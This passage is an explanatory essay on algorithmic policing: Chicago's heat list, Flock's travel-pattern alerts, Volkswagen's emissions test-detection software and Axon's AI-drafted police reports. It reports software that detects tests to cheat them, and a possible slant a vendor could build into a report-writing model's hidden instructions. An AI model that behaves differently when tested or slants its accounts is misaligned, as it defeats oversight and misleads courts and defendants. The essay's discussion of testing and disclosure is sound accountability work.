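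### Help or surveillance

Stanley thought the most important test was what happened to people after they were flagged. He did not object to research that treats violence as a public health problem, and he could see value in finding young people at risk and helping them. He wanted to know whether people on the list would get support and a way out of crime, or surveillance and hostile encounters with police.

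Chicago's heat list brought both offers of help and threats of harsher prosecution. During the pilot, one district's commander visited people on the list with a representative of a non-profit that arranged services for former offenders. The county sheriff used the scores to find people in custody for a voluntary program of conflict resolution and anger management. The city-wide warning visits were also supposed to connect people with social services, but anyone who had received one could face harsher charges at their next arrest. District commanders could also use the score to help choose people for a tougher prosecution program. No good figures exist on how many people got a job, counselling or a new place to live through the list.

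The data also suited policing better than public health. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for victims, but a driver arrested for speeding could get a score. The models counted arrests that never led to a conviction. Any officer could look up the scores, and from 2015 they appeared in arrest reports, where prosecutors could see them. One district commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought that all of them were gang members. The department's own data confirmed this for 16.3%. Having even a low score could evidently hurt a person's reputation.

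The department shut the program down on 1 November 2019, shortly after the federal money ran out, and the inspector general reported on it the following January. The ACLU of Illinois responded that the police "never should have used them at all". The inspector general did not go that far, but set conditions for any future attempt, including cleaner data, continuous evaluation and a distinction between arrests and convictions.

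### Flock and the generation of suspicion

A heat list at least starts with people the police have arrested, but Flock's cameras photograph every vehicle that passes. Chad Marlow, a policy lawyer at the ACLU, counts more than 120,000 of these cameras. Police can search the records to find a stolen car or trace a suspect's movements. In February 2025 the company announced tools that also look for patterns. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) describes one called Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states". The company reasons that trafficking and organised shoplifting often cross state lines.

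On 23 July 2025, in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, Stanley (2025) argued that this goes beyond investigating a suspicion police already have, as when they look up a car because a witness saw it leave a robbery. When software goes through everybody's journeys and reports the odd ones, the search itself creates the suspicion. Stanley objects to the database in either case, but he thinks the second use is worse because it puts every driver under assessment. *Flock expands pre-crime policing from air travel to road travel* (Papers, Please!, 2025) took up the distinction and called it a difference of kind as well as degree.

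Flock's wording doesn't make clear whether its product helps police find existing suspects or identifies new ones. A "suspect vehicle" could be one that police are already looking for, but Stanley reads it as a vehicle that becomes suspect because of where it has been. Flock's marketing also urges departments to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states", which supports his reading. The same announcement mentions homicide clearance rates of 100% in Tulsa and in Cobb County, Georgia. Those rates measure how many past crimes were solved, so they don't show that pattern alerts work.

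The distinction is also older and less clear than Stanley suggests. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the airport stop of a man who had paid cash, used another name and flown from Honolulu to Miami for two days. Each of these acts was legal, but together they matched what agents expected of a drug courier. Stanley accepts that an officer who sees something suspicious in the street may react to it. But the cameras increase the number of people under observation, and therefore the number of mistakes.

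### Why most alerts can be wrong

Stanley complained that the public knew nothing about the logic of Flock's algorithms, the data behind them or how often they were wrong. He asked whether anyone knew of a pattern of movement that identifies criminals without also flagging far more innocent people. He also worried that software trained on past criminal cases would treat living in a heavily policed neighbourhood as suspicious in itself.

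The answer to his question about innocent people depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a system is meant to detect. The following numbers are invented and do not describe Flock's product. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 vehicles are involved in crime, and that a system flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved in crime | 95 | 5 | 100 |
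| Not involved | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 alerts, 95 (about 9%) are right. The system is unlikely to flag any given innocent driver, but there are 999 innocent drivers for every guilty one. For half of the alerts to be right, it would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand innocent drivers.

A flagged vehicle is almost 90 times as likely to be involved in crime as a vehicle picked at random, so an alert could be a useful lead for a detective with time to check it. But if police searched every flagged vehicle at the roadside, they would search ten innocent people for every guilty one. Saunders and colleagues made the same point about the heat list, writing that false alarms matter little if the response takes few resources and does no harm, but matter a great deal if it is invasive. Stanley's question about help or surveillance therefore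 applies to Flock too. Without published error rates, nobody outside the company can say whether the real share of flagged vehicles involved in crime is 9%, 50%, or much lower than either.

### What happened on the road

*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, October 2026) describes a traffic stop involving Grace Knowles, a Virginian in her twenties on a road trip through several states. An officer stopped her after she left New Orleans, saying she had spent too long in the left lane. He asked her to prove she had been in the city, and relaxed when she produced a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He then told her he worked with the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He had thought she was lying about New Orleans because the system had no record of her there.

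Stanley writes that a surveillance system had flagged her travel as suspicious. Her account is also consistent with an officer looking at a map of her journey and drawing his own conclusion, and she did not say whose system it was. In either case, a gap in the camera records made her honest answer about New Orleans look like a lie. She could correct the mistake only because the officer told her about it and she had kept a pamphlet.

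Most drivers stopped because of an alert would never find out about it. Since *Whren v. United States* (1996), police may stop a car for a real traffic violation even if they want to investigate something else. They can therefore give a left-lane violation as the official reason for the stop and need not mention the alert.

TechSpot's *Police are pulling people over because license plate cameras say their travel* describes two other cases. In 2025 police stopped a man who had been driving between his Wisconsin home and Michigan, where marijuana is legal, because they thought he might be bringing some back. In 2026 an Oklahoma judge called a similar stop unconstitutional, even though the officers' suspicion was correct and they had found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

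The technology has moved further in the direction Stanley described. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) summarised an investigation by *WIRED*, whose reporters pieced together how a Flock tool called OS Investigate works from files exposed through the company's login pages. Fourteen of its ready-made searches need no plate, name or description. An officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, such as visiting three or more shops in three days, and gets back the vehicles or people that fit. Flock said the tool was still in testing. The files did not include the model's underlying instructions or any checks that run on Flock's servers, so the tool may have limits that the reporters could not see.

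Flock has also announced restrictions. It is cutting the standard time it keeps records from a month to a week, requiring a case code for every search, and giving all customers software that looks for misuse by officers. Marlow thought the shorter period might be a real improvement, depending on how much data police can preserve as evidence. He was scornful about requiring reasons for searches, since officers had got past an earlier version of the requirement by typing "hehehe". Keeping records for only a week would rule out some pattern searches, including one in OS Investigate that looks back 14 days, but would still cover much of a road trip, and police departments can choose to keep data for longer.

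A Florida representative has proposed requiring police to get a warrant before searching license plate databases. That would come close to writing Stanley's distinction into law, because police would need grounds for suspicion before they looked. But it might not cover automatic alerts unless the law also counts the software's continuous scanning as a search.

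## Software that outsiders cannot inspect: Volkswagen and AI-drafted police reports

Idaho called its budget formula a trade secret, and Flock does not disclose the algorithms behind its alerts. Stanley usually responds to this kind of secrecy by calling for open code. He did so in *The Virtues of Dumbness*, posted on 30 September 2015, a week after the public learned that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The cars kept within the legal limit during a test, but at other times, Stanley wrote, they emitted 15 to 35 times as much pollution as the law allowed.

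He explained the danger with a coin toss. Two teams accept the result because it can't depend on which of them is the underdog or whose coach is about to lose his job. If the referee used a computer instead, the teams would have to examine its code before trusting it, mainly to find out whether the program had any information about them. Stanley called the suspicion that something behind the scenes is manipulating the result "intelligence anxiety." He admitted to feeling it during losing streaks at Tetris, a game that depends on the shapes being random. Sometimes the suspicion is correct, as with a claw machine, where the operator can set how often it drops the toy.

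Stanley wanted Congress to require open code in every vehicle licensed for public roads. He wrote that under such a law, Volkswagen would not have evaded pollution rules for more than five years.

Stanley also recognised that people might want to know more than the code. A city could publish the code for its traffic lights and the value choices behind it, such as whether to favour short waits or fuel economy. "Mathematical transparency" would be harder to provide. He did not define the phrase, but he seems to have meant understanding why the system produces a particular result, and he conceded that this might be impossible. The best timings for a dense city grid may come from machine learning rather than rules written by a programmer, and a driver could still find a particular red light baffling.

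That concession weakens the case for open code more than Stanley acknowledged. The code of a conventional program like Volkswagen's contains the rule, but a neural network's code mostly describes how to combine millions or billions of numbers learned from data, and nobody can simply read a rule off those numbers.

### Reading the code or testing the car

Sam Hammond replied in October 2015 on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to government regulation of technology. He thought dumbness was irrelevant, since a physical coin can be weighted and a programmed one can be fair. He accused Stanley of ignoring the social value of trade secrecy, which can protect software makers' work in place of patents and copyright. He also denied that anyone needs source code to check a virtual coin, since it can be flipped thousands of times in a fraction of a second. Tests of cars in use had exposed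 Volkswagen.

Hammond was right about how the cheating was discovered, but these cars had already passed regulators' tests. Volkswagen knew what the official test looked like and wrote software to detect it. Road tests exposed the cheating because the software did not detect that the cars were being tested.

Testing with repeated coin flips has the same weakness. Ten thousand flips measure a coin's rate of heads to within about one percentage point, which is enough to catch most biased coins. But a program rigged only for a championship final would pass that test. If the condition that triggers the rigging occurs in one of every 10,000 situations, a thousand random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it.

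A skilled reader of the code could find that condition without triggering it. But someone would also have to check that the published code matched the code in the car, because a company willing to cheat on emissions might remove the condition from the published version. Open code would probably have worked on Volkswagen mainly as a deterrent. A regulator could protect trade secrets by reading the code in confidence, but that would not give the public the access Stanley wants. Hammond noted that Volkswagen had used copyright law to hide what it did, which supports Stanley's case more than his own.

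Independent testing also requires access to the product. In *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products*, Stanley (2024) urged cities not to buy police technology whose makers forbid independent evaluation. Flock had refused to let IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, obtain one of its plate readers, though IPVM had tested products from all of Flock's major competitors. Evolv, which sells AI metal detectors, publicised favourable results from a university laboratory. IPVM and the BBC then reported that the laboratory had colluded with the company to hide negative findings.

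Part of the problem is technical, because when a product works only through its maker's cloud service, the maker can decide who gets to test it. Hammond's method requires access to the thing being tested.

### How software drafts a police report

Axon, the leading seller of police body cameras, announced a product called Draft One in spring 2024. An officer selects a recording, and speech recognition turns the audio into text. Following hidden instructions about what a good report contains, an OpenAI language model uses the text to write a first-person account in the officer's name, with bracketed gaps for details the officer should add. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes it into the department's records.

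Stanley's *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (December 2024) explains why the ACLU opposes such products. In minor cases, the police report is often the only account besides the defendant's when prosecutors choose charges and negotiate pleas. Stanley said in StateScoop's *ACLU warns police shouldn't use generative AI to draft reports* that writing one is "not just a baloney paperwork side task".

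His first concern was reliability. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black English, and the language model may then build on those mistakes or add its own. In Utah, the software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and drafted a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Any officer would notice that error, but a crime drama in the background might have produced a more believable one.

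Axon's main safeguard is the officer's review. Departments can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers are reading, but Axon's chief executive said most agencies did not want this. Such sentences would be a poor test because they are much easier to spot than plausible mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected reports containing planted errors. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI drafts, and they may have taken less care in an exercise than they would with a real case.

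### Memory and reasons

Even a flawless draft would trouble Stanley, because he wants the officer's memory and the video to remain separate pieces of evidence. An officer may have noticed that someone seemed frightened, which an audio transcript may not show, and reading the software's account first can overwrite that memory. The account can also help an officer who acted unlawfully. For example, an officer who searched a car without good reason might find a remark that would have justified the search, in background audio they never heard at the time.

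Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested part of Stanley's warning about false drafts. They gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memory of the incident. Watching body-camera footage or looking for mistakes largely reduced this effect. The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there might remember it better. The result supports Stanley's warning. He doesn't want officers to see footage before giving their own account, but the study also suggests that footage can help once a false draft exists.

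Stanley's remaining worry is that AI-drafted reports could weaken a check on officers' discretion. Having to write down why they stopped or searched someone reminds officers of the legal limits on their power, and it lets supervisors see who doesn't know those limits. He takes this point from the law professor Andrew Ferguson, who develops it in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. It fits Stanley's older idea of guided discretion, which depends on someone reviewing the reasons a decision maker gives. If software supplies the reasons, the supervisor may review a justification that the officer never had in mind.

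### What a defendant would need

Suppose a report says that a man threatened an officer, and he denies it. To challenge that claim, he would want the recording, the transcript, the software's first draft and a record of the officer's changes. With these he could find out whether he made the threat or whether a transcription error, the language model or the officer introduced it. To argue that the software often makes this kind of mistake, he would also need its error rates, the model's version and its hidden instructions. Stanley points out that nothing would stop a vendor from instructing the model never to portray an officer as violating the Constitution.

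The Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defence evidence that favours it, but they cannot hand over a draft that no longer exists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One discarded its draft when the officer closed the window. An Axon manager had said in a webinar that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version.

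EFF replied that a report typed in a word processor has one author, while a Draft One report has two, the officer and the software. That seems right, at least for the first draft. Sentences that an officer writes and then discards show a witness changing their mind, but the software's sentences don't come from a witness.

Finding the affected cases was also difficult. Axon's logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from a few months because it required them to include a disclosure and could search for its wording.

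Cen, Ismael and Zheng argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) that AI-related legal claims with merit often end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models and protected databases.

### A vendor's interest in the wording

On 28 August 2026 Stanley returned to the Volkswagen example with an argument he had not seen elsewhere. The companies that sell report-writing software also sell other police equipment, so they have a stake in how reports describe that equipment. Vigilant Solutions, which makes license plate readers, once recommended in a training slideshow that officers leave the readers out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI report writer. Axon sells Tasers, which figure in many disputed arrests. Either company could adjust its model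 to omit a product or describe it favorably.

Stanley doubts that any company is doing this yet. His evidence shows a motive and an opportunity, and the slideshow shows only that one company tried to influence human authors.

Testing could reveal a slant without anyone inspecting the model's internals. An evaluator could take transcripts of several hundred incidents in which an officer uses a Taser, substitute a rival's stun gun, and compare the resulting drafts. Volkswagen's example suggests using recordings from ordinary police work, so that the software cannot easily detect a test. The evaluator would need to repeat the comparison after each update and have either Axon's permission or a law requiring access.

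### Accuracy and time

Axon ran a similar comparison for race, changing only the suspect's race in the transcripts of 382 sample reports. Its *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) reported no statistically significant difference in omissions, consistency with the transcript or the use of incriminating words. A second analysis, of transcripts that did not mention race, also found none. Both studies judged the drafts against the transcript, so neither could detect the errors that Stanley feared most, in which speech recognition mistranscribes a Black speaker before the language model starts writing.

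The company also asked 24 experts to rate 120 reports, half of them written with Draft One, without telling them which. Draft One's reports scored better for terminology and coherence and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but the experts did not rate accuracy.

Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues have since asked 92 police supervisors to rate reports from a set of 80, again without saying which involved AI. According to an ACLU post on the study, 20 of the 80 came from Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, but their ratings of overall quality did not reliably differ.

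The accuracy result had a p-value of 0.038, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the software had no effect. If the six ratings were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in five. All six were worse for the AI reports, though, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The ratings were supervisors' impressions, which are a weaker measure of accuracy than a comparison with what happened.

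The finding about oversight looks firmer. Supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. They noticed that the AI reports were less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from a transcript, but they approved reports with and without AI at the same rate, about 22%.

Axon promotes Draft One mainly as a way to save time. Axon (2025) says, based on user surveys, that the software has saved officers 2.2 million minutes over more than 100,000 reports. That is about 22 minutes a report, which looks too high because police in Fort Collins, Colorado, told KQED that the software cut the time per report from 23 minutes to eight. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial at one department, found no time saved. Adams said in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half of the officers who had used the software in that trial still believed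 it had saved them time.

According to EFF, police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One after three months, and their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved. This suggests that Axon's promise of speed conflicts with its reliance on human review. An officer who checks every sentence against memory and footage may save no time, and a department that records large time savings should ask whether its officers are checking the drafts.

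### New disclosure laws

The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 180* (2025) requires a disclaimer on any police report that generative AI helped to write, and the officer must certify that they reviewed the report for accuracy. This makes clear who is responsible for the report, but the Carnegie Mellon experiment suggests that an honest officer could sign the certification and still have missed a serious error.

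California went further with a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 524* summarises its requirements. Besides disclosure and a signature, agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. A defendant in California should now be able to compare the draft with the final report, which addresses much of Stanley's complaint about lost evidence. Neither state requires vendors to publish their hidden instructions or error rates.

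Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse police reports written with AI. One otherwise excellent report mentioned an officer who was never at the scene, and the prosecutors warned in a memo that an officer who vouched for such a report in court would be proven wrong. The Federation of American Scientists memo adds that defence lawyers could bring up the mistake every time that officer testified, for years afterwards.

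### Explanation or testing

Disclosure laws don't settle whether government should use a model that nobody can explain. In *Position: AI's growing due process problem*, the computer scientist Sunayana Rane (2025) argues that it should not where due process applies. Older scoring tools were hard to explain because they were secret, which publishing the formula could fix. With large neural networks, even the creators cannot say why the system reached a particular result, so they have no explanation to disclose. Rane would accept a simple statistical formula with a plain-English explanation, but would not let a language model end someone's disability benefits. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because Rane warns that the answers often sound believable but are false.

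People also give false reasons for their decisions. Rane's answer is that a person can be held accountable for lying.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, thinks government can use algorithms that are both accurate and explainable. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he recommends "glass box" models, which show the factors they use and the weight of each. He says research has found them as accurate as black boxes. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) argues that government should have to justify any use of a black box in criminal cases. Garrett's example is Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after a facial recognition match. Arteaga spent nearly four years in jail before trial, fighting for information about the system.

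Garrett's claim about accuracy is most convincing for the kind of data Idaho and Chicago used, such as assessment answers and arrest counts. It is much less convincing for software that recognises faces, transcribes speech or writes prose, where the practical alternative to a black box may be a person doing the work.

Garrett also wants government to test these systems. Idaho shows why an explanation is not enough, since a formula can be simple enough to print on one page and still rest on bad data. Testing can estimate the risk of error that courts weigh under *Mathews*, but a person can't learn from a 5% error rate whether their own result is wrong.

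How much explanation due process requires should depend on what else a person can use to contest the result. Someone whose care budget is cut can dispute only the reasons, so an unexplainable model is unacceptable there, however well it performs in tests. A defendant who has the recording and the first draft can show that a sentence in a police report is false without knowing why the model wrote it. Preserved evidence and independent testing could therefore be enough to expose the software's errors in police reports, though they would not restore an officer's altered memory. To address the memory problem, Stanley suggests that officers dictate their own account and let a computer transcribe and tidy it, keeping the audio. The defence could then check the report against the officer's own words and question the officer about them.
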